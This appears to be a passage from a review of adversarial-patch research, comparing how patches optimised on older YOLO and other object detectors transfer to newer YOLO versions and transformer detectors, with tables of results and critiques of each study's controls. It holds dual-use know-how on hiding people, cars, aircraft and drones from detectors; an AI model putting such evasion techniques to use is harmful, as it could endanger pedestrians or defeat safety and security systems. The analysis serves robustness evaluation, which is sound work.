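A forward test takes a patch made using an older detector and tries it on a newer one, as happens when an operator upgrades. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, 2020) reports a forward test from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3. The researchers fixed flat screens to the back and side of a parked car and filmed it from four metres away while moving through a quarter circle. The screens switched patches as the camera moved. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector returned no box labelled "car", even if it labelled the car a truck.

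| Score that the patch lowered | Success on YOLOv2 | Success on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 40% | 10.5% |
| Class | 41.3% | 13.8% |
| Objectness × class | 80% | 11.7% |

The combined score doubled the success rate on the source detector but did not improve transfer. The 10% to 14% success rate on YOLOv3 may overstate the patches' effect, because Hoory and colleagues did not report how often YOLOv3 missed or mislabelled the car when the screens were blank. They write that the patches worked very well on YOLOv3 from behind the car and poorly from the side, but they give no separate rates. If each view supplied half of the frames, the success rate from behind was at most about 28%.

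The same patches failed on Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector from 2017, and on Fast R-CNN, the 2015 predecessor of Faster R-CNN. The paper again gives no figures for these tests. Even on YOLOv2, the best success rate fell from 80% in the underground car park to 23.2% outdoors on a sunny day, because sunlight reflected off the screens.

Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) ran a fuller set of forward tests in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*. Their patch sits on a car's bonnet and makes the detector label the car as a bus, rather than hiding it. They pasted the patch into traffic camera footage and measured the share of cars whose label changed. Their control was a patch of randomly coloured pixels.

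| Source of the patch | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 3.1% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 90.5% | 42.5% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| YOLOv4 | 23.1% | 88.0% | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| YOLOv5s | 9.7% | 10.4% | 94.6% | 47.8% |

The YOLOv3 patch kept nearly half of its effect when tested on YOLOv4 and only slightly less on YOLOv5s. The YOLOv4 patch was much weaker on YOLOv5s, even though YOLOv4 is one generation closer to it. These figures may understate how much the patches disrupted the newer detectors, because a car that the detector missed entirely would count as a failed attack.

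Shapira and colleagues also report "double detections", in which the detector returns both a car and a bus for the same vehicle. These cannot simply be added to the successes, because the two figures total 106.8% for the YOLOv5s patch on its own detector, and on YOLOv3 even the random patch produced double detections on 40.6% of the cars. Since transfer was only partial, the group then optimised patches on several detectors at once.

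Vanishing patches transferred to newer detectors more successfully in *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023). The method needs no access to a detector's internals. A generative network trained to produce realistic images generates patches, and a search procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's input to lower the detector's scores. Lapid et al. pasted the patches onto people in INRIA photographs and tested detectors with COCO weights.

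YOLOv5s had an AP of 94.0% on the unaltered photographs. A patch made on YOLOv5s lowered this to 28.6%, and patches made on the small "tiny" networks of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 lowered it to 36.0% and 36.4%. The tiny YOLOv3 patch transferred less well to tiny YOLOv4, where it left an AP of 50.9%, compared with 16.3% for a patch made on tiny YOLOv4.

Lapid and colleagues did not test a plain patch as a control, but some of their weaker methods can stand in for one. Patches found by random search left the three YOLO detectors with an AP between 73.6% and 79.6%, so occlusion probably accounts for no more than about 20 points of any drop. Tiny YOLOv3's AP on clean images is exactly 100%, higher than that of any other detector in the test, which suggests that the labels came from its own detections. If so, the other detectors' scores measure how closely they agreed with tiny YOLOv3.

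### Aircraft seen from above

In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested ten detectors of aircraft in aerial images, and they later extended the comparison to twenty. Their contextual background attack (CBA) surrounds an aircraft with an adversarial pattern and leaves the aircraft itself uncovered. For comparison, they also made patches using older methods, including that of Thys and colleagues. In the digital tests, they scored each detector against its own detections on clean images, so clean AP was 100%.

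Lian and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch is known for transferring poorly, and they note this themselves, but their digital results hardly show it. The CBA patch from YOLOv2 left YOLOv3 with an AP of 77.7%, and YOLOv3's own patch left it with 75.4%. Both patches were rather weak, and the YOLOv2 patch was also weak on YOLOv2, where it left an AP of 62.6%.

The patches transferred poorly in a test with printed copies. The researchers placed 18 model aircraft, at a scale of 1:400, on the printed patches and recorded each detector's average confidence, counting any confidence below 0.2 as zero. The table gives the results for the patch made on YOLOv2.

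| Target detector | No patch | YOLOv2 patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.879 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.816 | 0.822 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.901 | 0.893 |
| RetinaNet | 0.988 | 0.206 |
| RepPoints | 0.875 | 0.000 |

The patch trained on YOLOv2 had almost no effect on later YOLO versions, but it stopped RepPoints from detecting its targets and severely weakened RetinaNet. Both of those detectors also came out after YOLOv2 but are outside the YOLO family, so belonging to the same family did not predict transfer in this test. Lian and colleagues suspect that a poor detector such as YOLOv2 provides too little information to train a patch well, but that doesn't explain why the patch worked so well on RepPoints.

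YOLOv3 was a better source model. A printed patch made against it lowered the confidence of the five YOLOv5 size variants from 0.816–0.911 without the patch to 0.194–0.643 with it. The smallest variant, YOLOv5n, was affected most.

The gap between the digital and printed results comes from patch placement as well as printing. In the digital tests the CBA patches lay beside the aircraft, whereas in the printed tests the model aircraft stood in the middle of them. The printed tests had no plain background for comparison. However, patches from another attack, placed in the same position at the same size, barely changed the predictions, so a patterned surround alone is probably not enough to hide an aircraft.

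### From newer versions back to older ones

Backward tests, from a newer source to an older target, matter to operators who keep an old detector while patch-makers work with current ones. Shapira and colleagues found much weaker transfer in this direction. Their YOLOv5s patch relabelled about 10% of cars on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, only six or seven percentage points more than random colours did. The same patch relabelled 47.8% on Faster R-CNN, even though that detector is older than both and has a different architecture, both of which would be expected to weaken transfer.

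Lian and colleagues' printed patches transferred better from newer detectors to older ones than the reverse. Patches from three sizes of YOLOv5 (n, m and x) lowered YOLOv3's confidence from 0.897 to between 0.131 and 0.373, and all three reduced YOLOv2's to zero. In the digital tests, YOLOv3 scored 64.9% against the CBA patch from YOLOv5n, more than ten points lower than against its own patch.

Transfer ratios allow a rough comparison of the two directions. The control is a random patch for Shapira and colleagues and a patch found by random search for Lapid and colleagues. The figures for Lian and colleagues come from digital patches made by the method of Thys and colleagues and pasted onto the aircraft. The stand-in control is a patch they optimised by the same method on a transformer-based detector, which left the YOLO versions below with at least 88% of their AP.

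| Older and newer detector | Paper | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, YOLOv4 | Shapira and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| YOLOv3, YOLOv5s | Shapira and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| YOLOv4, YOLOv5s | Shapira and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Tiny YOLOv3, tiny YOLOv4 | Lapid and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Tiny YOLOv3, YOLOv5s | Lapid and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Tiny YOLOv4, YOLOv5s | Lapid and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.35 |
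| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 | Lian and colleagues | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| YOLOv2, YOLOv5s | Lian and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| YOLOv3, YOLOv5s | Lian and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Forward transfer is stronger in all three of Shapira and colleagues' pairs, in two of Lapid and colleagues' three, and in none of Lian and colleagues'. So release order does not determine how well a patch transfers. Network size may matter more. The newest detector in Shapira and colleagues' test was also a small variant. Lapid and colleagues used small networks throughout, and their patch from YOLOv5s worked much better on older versions. But the two papers also differ in the object attacked, the patch's purpose and how it was made, so this is only a guess.

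The high ratios from the aerial tests are easy to overrate because the white-box harm was small. On YOLOv5s, the YOLOv2 patch lowered AP by 18 points beyond the stand-in control, and YOLOv5s's own patch lowered it by only 23.5.

### Six designs and their controls

Only two of the six papers included a patch intended purely as an occlusion control.

| Paper | Position of the patch | Measure | Occlusion control |
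|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Corner of the image, 40 by 40 pixels | mAP over 20 classes | None |
| Wu and colleagues | On people | AP for people | Grey, noise and photographs |
| Hoory and colleagues | Screens on a real car | Frames with no "car" label | None |
| Shapira and colleagues | On car bonnets | Cars relabelled "bus" | Random colours |
| Lian and colleagues | On, beside or around aircraft | AP, or average confidence | None |
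| Lapid and colleagues | On people, 25% of the box | AP for people | None |

The papers' test designs differ too much for a comparison of their figures to show that one upgrade is safer than another. Three of the papers cover the upgrade from YOLOv3 to YOLOv5s, with ratios of 0.40, 0.84 and 0.81. Some of the spread comes from the target detectors. Lian and colleagues trained theirs on aerial images, so their YOLOv5s has the same architecture as the one used by Lapid and colleagues but different weights.

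Comparisons within one paper are safer, though chance still affects them. Lapid and colleagues ran their method on tiny YOLOv4 with eight combinations of settings, and the patches left its AP between 16.3% and 33.3%. They then used the best patch from each source detector in the transfer test. Given the 17-point spread on the source detector, a ten-point gap between two transferred patches may mean little. Picking the best of eight also makes each patch look strong on its source detector, which lowers the transfer ratios.

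The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that patches often keep part of their effect across these generations. This holds in the two papers with a proper control, and for people, cars and aircraft. Patches retain anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their white-box effect, and neither the number of generations crossed nor the detector's family name is a good predictor of the amount. An operator who moved from YOLOv3 to YOLOv5 could not have assumed that the upgrade removed a known weakness.

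None of the six papers tested a YOLO version later than YOLOv5, so they provide no direct evidence on whether their patches transfer to YOLOv8. Most of the patches worked by lowering the objectness score, which YOLOv8 does not have.

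## Large comparisons across YOLO generations

The 2024 study by Bayer and colleagues covers detectors with and without an objectness score. They did the study because earlier papers had discussed transfer only briefly, as a secondary matter.

### Twenty-eight detectors and 280 patches

The study covers 28 networks in six groups: YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, all with official weights trained on COCO. For each network, Bayer and colleagues optimised ten patches on INRIA's pedestrian images. They pasted every patch onto the people in the test images, at the same place and scale for every detector, and ran all 28 networks on the patched images. This gives 784 pairs of source and target networks, 28 of them white-box, with ten patches tested for each pair. They ran the comparison once on INRIA test images and once on COCO images of people.

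Two heatmaps show the results, with brighter cells marking larger drops in mAP from the clean images. These drops include the effect of occlusion, but noise and grey patches have their own columns, so a reader can compare each optimised patch with unoptimised ones.

Patches made for detectors older than YOLOv8 can still harm newer detectors that lack the objectness score the patches were designed to lower. YOLO-NAS has only class scores, but patches that lowered YOLOv7's objectness score harmed YOLO-NAS more than patches optimised on it directly. The same was true of RT-DETR.

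This comparison is a weak test, however, because YOLO-NAS patches had little effect on nearly all detectors. YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 networks (n and s) were the poor sources on both test sets. Patches from almost every other source harmed YOLO-NAS more than its own did, with exceptions only among the other poor sources. The optimisation is probably at fault, since a patch that hardly works on its own source has little effect to transfer. The paper's summary describes YOLO-NAS as robust, but an operator who tested it only with its own patches would overestimate its robustness.

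The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 networks were the best sources of patches. The study's main finding is that, within a group, patches from a larger network usually transferred better than those from a smaller one, though Bayer and colleagues name YOLOv7-e6e as one of the exceptions. The weakness of patches made on a small variant is little reassurance to an operator running that variant on a camera, because patches from a larger network may harm the detector more.

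The two-headed loss may partly explain YOLOv10's lead as a source, but it does not explain YOLOv9's, because the YOLOv9 patches used the same single-score loss as the weak patches from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the small YOLOv8 networks.

The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 networks were also more resistant to patches from the other four groups, but this does not show that they would resist patches made on YOLOv9 or YOLOv10. Only networks that were large enough showed this resistance. An operator who moved from YOLOv7 to a large YOLOv10 could expect an existing patch to lose some of its effect, but a move to the smallest YOLOv10 might not help. Anyone who stayed on YOLOv7 would be exposed to patches from the newer versions, which transferred best.

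The ranking of sources was much the same on the COCO images as on INRIA. The patches generally reduced detection more on COCO, where even the mildest did noticeable harm, and the YOLOv7 networks were far more sensitive. Occlusion explains some of the difference, because plain noise also did much more harm on COCO. Bayer and colleagues conclude that the effect carries over to an entirely different dataset, and in 2026 Bayer and colleagues cited the study as evidence of high "network and dataset transferability". However, only the evaluation images had changed, and every detector had been trained on COCO.

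The study also covers only detectors released from YOLOv7 through YOLOv10, so it does not test the early patches made on YOLOv2 or YOLOv3, or an upgrade to YOLO11. It does not establish that newer detectors are generally better sources and harder targets. That pattern rests on two of the six groups, and YOLO-NAS, which came out after YOLOv7, produced much weaker patches than most of the other detectors.

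### A table with two readings

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* covers a longer span, with a matrix of eight detectors from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 plus Faster R-CNN. Its method, TriPatch, lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, as most vanishing attacks do, and adds two loss terms, one that pushes predicted boxes away from the true ones and one that penalises overlap between high-scoring boxes to disrupt non-maximum suppression. The tests stop at YOLOv9, so they don't show whether the overlap term works against YOLOv10, which runs without non-maximum suppression.

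Each entry in the matrix is the mAP that remains under attack, measured with the detector's own clean detections as ground truth, so clean mAP is 100%. It is unclear which detector in each pair is the target, because the table's header labels the rows "Victim" and the columns "Trained on", but the accompanying text puts the victims on the horizontal axis and the source detectors on the vertical axis.

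For YOLOv2 and YOLOv9 on INRIA, the two entries are 15.67% and 0.31%. If the header is right, a patch made on YOLOv2 leaves YOLOv9 with an mAP of 0.31%, which means it works better on YOLOv9 than YOLOv9's own patch does. If the text is right, the YOLOv2 patch leaves YOLOv9 with 15.67%, and the YOLOv9 patch leaves YOLOv2 with 0.31%. The white-box entries are the same on either reading, and they are the only ones the paper repeats when it compares TriPatch with other methods, so that comparison doesn't show which reading is right.

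The text's reading is more plausible because it makes the results much more ordinary. If the header is right, the YOLOv2 patch beats the white-box patch on all seven other detectors on INRIA, sometimes by a very large margin. For example, it leaves Faster R-CNN with 1.15%, compared with 28.40% for Faster R-CNN's own patch. If the text is right, YOLOv2 is an easy target, which every patch reduces to 1.15% or less, and Faster R-CNN is a hard one. No transferred patch then beats a target's own by more than 2.8 points on either dataset. Lian and colleagues also found weak transfer from YOLOv2, though with aircraft instead of people.

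The table below follows the text's reading. If the header is right after all, the forward and backward figures change places.

| Older and newer detector | INRIA, forward | INRIA, backward | COCO, forward | COCO, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, YOLOv9 | 15.67% | 0.31% | 6.15% | 5.76% |
| YOLOv3, YOLOv9 | 22.15% | 13.29% | 14.67% | 8.51% |
| YOLOv4, YOLOv9 | 20.31% | 31.64% | 10.31% | 17.72% |
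| YOLOv5, YOLOv8 | 19.85% | 8.94% | 11.85% | 5.87% |
| YOLOv5, YOLOv9 | 23.47% | 7.76% | 13.47% | 4.91% |
| YOLOv8, YOLOv9 | 25.68% | 12.41% | 8.23% | 6.45% |

Read this way, the older patch does less damage in five of the six pairs on both datasets. That fits what Bayer and colleagues found, that YOLOv9 is a good source of patches and a resistant target. The exception is YOLOv4, which kept a relatively high mAP under patches from every source. For YOLOv2 and YOLOv9 on COCO, the two figures are nearly equal, so the confusion over the axes hardly matters for that pair.

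Forward transfer is strong on either reading. The YOLOv2 patch leaves YOLOv9 with at most 15.67% on INRIA, against 6.95% for YOLOv9's own patch. The matrix has no occlusion control, but UPC, a weaker published method that left YOLOv9 with 57.63%, can serve as a rough substitute. With that baseline, the transfer ratio from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 is 0.83 on the less favourable reading, even though the two detectors are seven releases apart.

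It is unclear how far to trust such a figure, because the text also contradicts the table elsewhere. The text states that the attacks were generally more effective on INRIA than on COCO. The table shows the opposite, with 55 of the 64 entries lower on COCO and an average remaining mAP of 9.7% on COCO and 15.7% on INRIA. Bayer and colleagues also saw larger falls on COCO, so the table is probably right. The text also refers to seven detectors, while the table has eight. Given these errors, the text alone should not settle the question of the axes, and the matrix is better evidence that patches transfer than of which direction of transfer is stronger.

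### Published patches on drone detectors

Quaranta (2025), in the Politecnico di Torino master's thesis *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, took ten patches directly from the literature and tested them on medium-sized YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 networks. Five came from a study on hiding objects from aerial cameras, four came from Thys and colleagues, and one was Brown and colleagues' patch for attacking classifiers. Quaranta had fine-tuned two copies of each detector to find drones, one on real images and the other on real and synthetic images.

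The patches had little effect. The column labels in the results table are wrong, because the table shows the F1 score, which is an average of precision and recall, falling further than either of them, and that can't happen. The figures agree with the detectors' clean scores if the columns labelled precision, recall and F1 hold F1, precision and recall respectively. The thesis reports that recall sometimes rose under attack, but with the labels corrected, precision rose instead.

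With the columns corrected, the most harmful published patch lowered recall as follows.

| Training images | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 7 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| Real and synthetic | 17 points | 3 points | 10 points |

Quaranta concludes that newer YOLO versions are more resilient, but the table only partly supports this. On average, YOLOv5 lost about twice as much recall as either successor, but YOLOv8 lost more than YOLOv5 in the first row, and YOLOv10 lost more than YOLOv8 in the second. Two copies of the same architecture differ by 6 to 10 points, about as much as the generations do. Recall changes in steps of one point throughout the thesis, which suggests a test set of roughly a hundred drones, so a difference of a few points may represent a few drones.

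The three most harmful patches all came from the aerial study and showed concentric, eye-like shapes. Quaranta therefore drew a patch with three such eyes by hand, without optimisation. It lowered recall by 0 to 14 points, about the same as the second and third most harmful published patches. The harm those patches did to the drone detectors may therefore not have come from their optimised pixels.

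This is a poor test of detector generations, as Quaranta partly acknowledges. The patches were designed for other kinds of object and none was optimised on the drone detectors, so there is no white-box result for comparison. The result is still of some practical use because it shows that a patch copied from a paper may have almost no effect on a detector fine-tuned for another task, whatever the detector's version.

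Quaranta then optimised new patches on the three detectors trained on real images and tested each patch on all three. This comparison is cleaner because the class and the training images stay the same while the architecture changes. The patches used a palette of white, blue and black to match a drone against the sky. In the first tests, a single patch sat in the middle of the drone. In the second, a three-by-three grid of copies covered the whole drone, cut to its outline and shaded to follow its surface. White and random-noise patches served as controls. The figures are the loss of recall in percentage points, so negative figures are gains.

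| Patch | Single, YOLOv5 | Single, YOLOv8 | Single, YOLOv10 | Tiled, YOLOv5 | Tiled, YOLOv8 | Tiled, YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | 7 | 3 | 27 | 25 | 9 |
| Random noise | 12 | 4 | −1 | 34 | 23 | 17 |
| Optimised on YOLOv5 | 57 | 1 | 7 | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| Optimised on YOLOv8 | 6 | 59 | 2 | 38 | 30 | 26 |
| Optimised on YOLOv10 | 5 | 5 | 26 | 39 | 31 | 34 |

The single patches hardly transferred. The YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 patches each reduced their own detector's recall by almost 60 points, but on the other detectors they mostly reduced it no more than a white square did. Only the transfer from YOLOv5 to YOLOv10 exceeded both controls, with a loss of 7 points compared with at most 3 for the controls.

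Much of the tiled patterns' apparently far greater transferability comes from covering the whole drone, although the thesis describes the YOLOv10 pattern as transferring "extremely well". On YOLOv5, random noise lowered the score by 34 points, more than the pattern optimised on YOLOv5 itself did. On YOLOv8, the two transferred patterns lowered the score by 1 and 6 points more than plain white did. There is a clear additional effect only on YOLOv10, where the patterns from the two older detectors lowered the score by 8 and 9 points more than noise did, and YOLOv10's own pattern by 17 points more. A mosaic of all three patches did more harm than noise on every detector, by 8 points on YOLOv5 and 17 on YOLOv10.

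The colours of the single patches also affected transfer. The patch from YOLOv8 lowered YOLOv5's recall by 6 points with a blue palette, 21 with sand tones and 31 with green tones. Transfer from YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 was weaker in all three palettes, at 1 point for blue and 10 and 14 for the other two. YOLOv10 was the most resistant target with the sand and green palettes, and no transferred single patch in any of the three palettes lowered its recall by more than 7 points.

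Single patches made on YOLOv10 also transferred poorly, never lowering another detector's recall by more than 5 points, although Bayer and colleagues had found YOLOv10 one of the best sources. Bayer and colleagues applied their loss to the raw scores of both heads, whereas Quaranta lowered the confidence of the final detections and had to edit the Ultralytics software so that gradients could reach the patch. The networks, images and colours differed too, so the loss may not be the only reason for the conflicting results. A ranking of source detectors seems to hold only for a particular way of making patches.

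### YOLO11 and YOLO12

In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers from the same Fraunhofer institute as Bayer and colleagues optimised patterns on YOLOv10b alone and tested them on YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and YOLO12, the newest version in any of these studies. They chose YOLOv10 because the 2024 comparison had found it a good source. All the networks used official COCO weights.

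Their patterns resemble the angular "splinter" camouflage on some uniforms. A Voronoi diagram divides an area into cells around a set of seed points, so that each pixel belongs to its nearest seed. Each seed here has a fixed colour from a camouflage palette, and the optimisation only moves the 256 seeds around. With hard borders between cells, a tiny shift of a seed would leave almost every pixel unchanged and give the optimiser nothing to follow. The researchers therefore made each pixel a weighted mixture of all the seed colours, with the weights

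w(i) = exp(−d(i)/τ) / Σ exp(−d(k)/τ),

where d(i) is the pixel's distance from seed i and the sum runs over all the seeds. The constant τ sets how soft the borders are, and at the value in the study, 0.001, most of them still look sharp.

The control is unusually good because it uses random Voronoi patterns with the same palette and number of cells as the optimised ones. When pasted as patches onto people in COCO photographs, the optimised patterns lowered YOLOv10b's AP by only 0.02 to 0.06 more than the random ones did. When the patterns instead replaced all the clothing on computer-generated people, YOLOv10b's AP was 0.59 to 0.70 with the random patterns and 0.26 to 0.29 with the optimised ones.

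The clothing patterns transferred well. Averaged over all the tested networks and five palettes, AP fell by about 0.37 from the control, close to the average drop of about 0.36 on YOLOv10b itself with the test set's original backgrounds. YOLOv9e lost the least, 0.18, followed by YOLOv12n with 0.27. YOLOv10s lost the most, 0.51, and YOLOv9s lost 0.50. Every YOLO11 and YOLO12 network therefore lost at least 0.27 AP to patterns optimised on an older version.

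YOLOv9e and YOLOv9s belong to the same generation but are almost at opposite ends of the range, so the version number alone is a poor predictor of how a detector will fare. Size is not a simple guide either. The smallest network of a generation scored about 20 AP points lower than the largest even under the control patterns, so its score had less room to fall. The modest drop for YOLOv12n may reflect this low starting point more than real resistance. YOLOv9e is a large network, so a low starting point doesn't explain its small loss, which agrees with the resistance that Bayer and colleagues saw in large YOLOv9 networks.

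*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* advises caution about its transfer results because all the patterns came from a single source network. The test is also indirect evidence about small patches, because the patterns covered far more of each person than a chest patch would and the people were synthetic.

In *Generating Naturalistic Adversarial Patch Using Generative AI for Robustness Evaluation*, Sya'ban, Rinaldi and Rahardjo used smaller patches to attack a YOLOv8x model they had fine-tuned on 18 classes of Indonesian traffic sign. Their generator starts from simple hand-drawn sketches, such as a star or a car, and alters them to lower the detector's confidence while keeping the look of graffiti. A separate module fits each patch to the sign's outline, angle and lighting. As a control, they placed the unaltered sketches on the signs.

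Sya'ban and colleagues report an "attack success rate" of 8.02% on YOLOv8x and 9.85% on YOLO12x. This rate is the proportional drop in mAP from the clean images, not the share of signs hidden, and it includes the harm done by the sketch underneath the patches. The higher figure for YOLO12x therefore does not by itself show that the patches worked better on a detector four releases newer than on their source, YOLOv8x. The sketch's share of the drop is clear for the two YOLOv8 networks.

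| mAP (IoU 0.5 to 0.95) | YOLOv8x, the source | YOLOv8n |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.885 | 0.861 |
| Unaltered sketch | 0.860 | 0.807 |
| Adversarial patch | 0.814 | 0.757 |
| Reported success rate | 8.02% | 12.08% |
| Harm beyond the sketch | 0.046 | 0.050 |

By the reported rate, the patches were 50% more effective on YOLOv8n than on their source. The two are almost equal after subtracting the sketch's own effect, because the small network was more easily disturbed by anything drawn on a sign. The figure for YOLO12x is also measured from the clean images, so its lead of less than two percentage points over YOLOv8x may come from the sketches instead of better transfer. It is reasonable to conclude that the patches did not fail on YOLO12x. However, they did little harm to any detector, and even their source kept 92% of its clean mAP.

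## From convolutional to transformer detectors

The upgrades so far have mostly replaced one convolutional network with another. An operator may instead switch to a transformer detector, hoping that patches tuned to convolutional networks will stop working. Bayer and colleagues' 2024 comparison gives reason to doubt this, because patches trained on YOLOv7 harmed RT-DETR more than patches trained on RT-DETR itself.

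Patch transfer depends heavily on which part of the detector is a transformer. DETR and RT-DETR keep a convolutional backbone, but other detectors use a transformer for the backbone too, commonly Swin, which computes attention within small windows of the image. YOLOS, which is not one of the numbered YOLO releases, is built on a plain vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into squares and processes them as a sequence. A patch made on YOLOv5 is therefore optimized against kinds of layers that DETR also has but YOLOS mostly lacks.

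### A transfer study without a transfer test

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) optimised a separate patch on each of four ViTs, all classifiers that judge whether a cropped picture shows a person. Only the method for making the patches came from research on convolutional detectors. The paper's introduction instead describes patches made on YOLOv5 and transferred to transformer-based person detectors. It also names CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, among the models studied, but none of the four ViTs was a CLIP model.

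With the patches applied, the classifiers missed between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. These figures are white-box success rates, although Cools and colleagues present them as proof that patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. They also include an unknown number of misses caused by the patch covering the person, because the test patches measured 30% to 60% of the image size, the pictures were cropped closely around a person, and there was no plain patch for comparison. One table gives the clean recall of one of the four networks as 68.58%, so that network may have missed almost a third of the people before any patch was added.

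The paper reports only one transfer result, from a single photograph, in which a patch made on one ViT lowered another ViT's probability of "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%. It therefore leaves open whether a patch made on YOLOv5 works on a transformer detector or a vision-language model.

### Patches from driving research

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested patches from convolutional detectors on a transformer in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. They used INRIA photographs to optimise patches on eight detectors, one at a time: five YOLO networks from versions 2 to 4, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD, a one-stage convolutional detector from 2016. The targets included YOLOv8, YOLO11 and the transformer RT-DETRv2, a revised RT-DETR.

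The table gives each detector's mAP under patches made with the paper's own method, P3A, which lowers both the detector's confidence and the overlap between predicted and true boxes at the same time. The paper treats each detector's clean detections as the ground truth, so clean mAP is 100%.

| Source of the patch | RT-DETRv2 | YOLOv8 | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 29.85% | 53.08% | 44.46% |
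| YOLOv3 | 45.70% | 56.98% | 41.92% |
| Tiny YOLOv3 | 56.47% | 64.31% | 52.95% |
| YOLOv4 | 48.36% | 58.41% | 50.63% |
| Tiny YOLOv4 | 59.94% | 67.11% | 57.14% |
| YOLOv5 | 54.15% | 61.06% | 51.85% |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.97% | 58.04% | 47.71% |
| SSD | 59.86% | 62.27% | 55.07% |
| Mean | 50.0% | 60.2% | 50.2% |

Under attack, RT-DETRv2 scored lower than YOLOv8 regardless of the source detector, and about the same as YOLO11 on average. It also scored lower than YOLOv8 in all eight comparisons that used patches made by T-SEA, the older method of Huang and colleagues. Replacing YOLOv5 with RT-DETRv2 would have given an operator no more protection from these patches than replacing it with YOLOv8.

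Cao and colleagues also tested the eight older detectors on one another's patches. Against the other detectors' patches, each kept on average between 26% (tiny YOLOv3) and 63% (YOLOv4) of its mAP. RT-DETRv2's 50% is well within that range, though this comparison assumes that both sets of tests were averaged over the same images.

A fall in mAP can exaggerate the danger to a pedestrian. The patches sometimes make a detector draw several badly fitting boxes for one person, which lowers mAP even though a car would still brake. Cao and colleagues therefore also counted the images in which at least one person had no predicted box touching them. By that stricter measure, the P3A patches succeeded in 47% of images on YOLO11, 43% on RT-DETRv2 and 38% on YOLOv8. RT-DETRv2, the transformer, again falls between two convolutional detectors, though by this measure it looks slightly safer than YOLO11.

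It is uncertain how much of this harm comes from occlusion, because Cao and colleagues report results for random patches only on the eight older detectors. Those patches left mAP between 80% and 88%. Occlusion could account for RT-DETRv2's whole loss only if a random patch harmed it at least two and a half times as much as it harmed any of the older detectors. That is unlikely, but differences in sensitivity to occlusion could easily explain the ten-point gap between RT-DETRv2 and YOLOv8. There is also no transfer ratio for RT-DETRv2, because Cao and colleagues did not optimise a patch on it.

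The other driving study includes the controls but does not test a transformer detector. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and tested it on SSD. On COCO images, SSD's mAP was 32.08% with this patch, 52.07% with a plain white patch, and 21.00% with a patch optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD together. Relative to the white patch, the patch optimised without SSD lowered mAP by 0.64 times as much as the one optimised with it, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.64.

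Zhu and colleagues also left out each of the other detectors in turn. A patch trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD left YOLOv5 at 28.15%, only 4.5 points above the patch trained partly on YOLOv5 itself. Transfer between different convolutional designs can therefore be strong even after a correction for occlusion. A comparable figure for a transformer target would show whether transfer is weaker when the architecture changes from convolutional to transformer.

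### A benchmark of faint perturbations

The best-known evidence of a difference between convolutional and transformer detectors comes from pixel-level attacks rather than patches. These attacks change the whole image, usually by amounts too small to notice. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared four of them on seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on Pascal VOC 2007. They conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors.

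The table shows the proportional drop in mAP for two of the attacks. EBAD is designed to make the detector mislabel objects. OSFD, the strongest attack in the benchmark, distorts the features the network relies on and can cause any kind of error.

| Target | Backbone | EBAD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 39.0% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
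| DETR | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 53.9% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet (convolutional) | 12.1% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T (transformer) | 17.1% | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% (white-box) |
| DINO | Swin-L (transformer) | 4.5% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

DINO, a later descendant of DETR, has clearly different results from the other detectors in the table, but the others' results do not split by whether they use a transformer. DETR makes its predictions with a transformer, yet its performance dropped about as much as that of FCOS, a convolutional detector with the same type of backbone. Under EBAD, it dropped more than FCOS's. Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone lost over three quarters of its mAP to OSFD attacks made on convolutional detectors. It resisted EBAD well, but so did YOLOX, which has no transformer.

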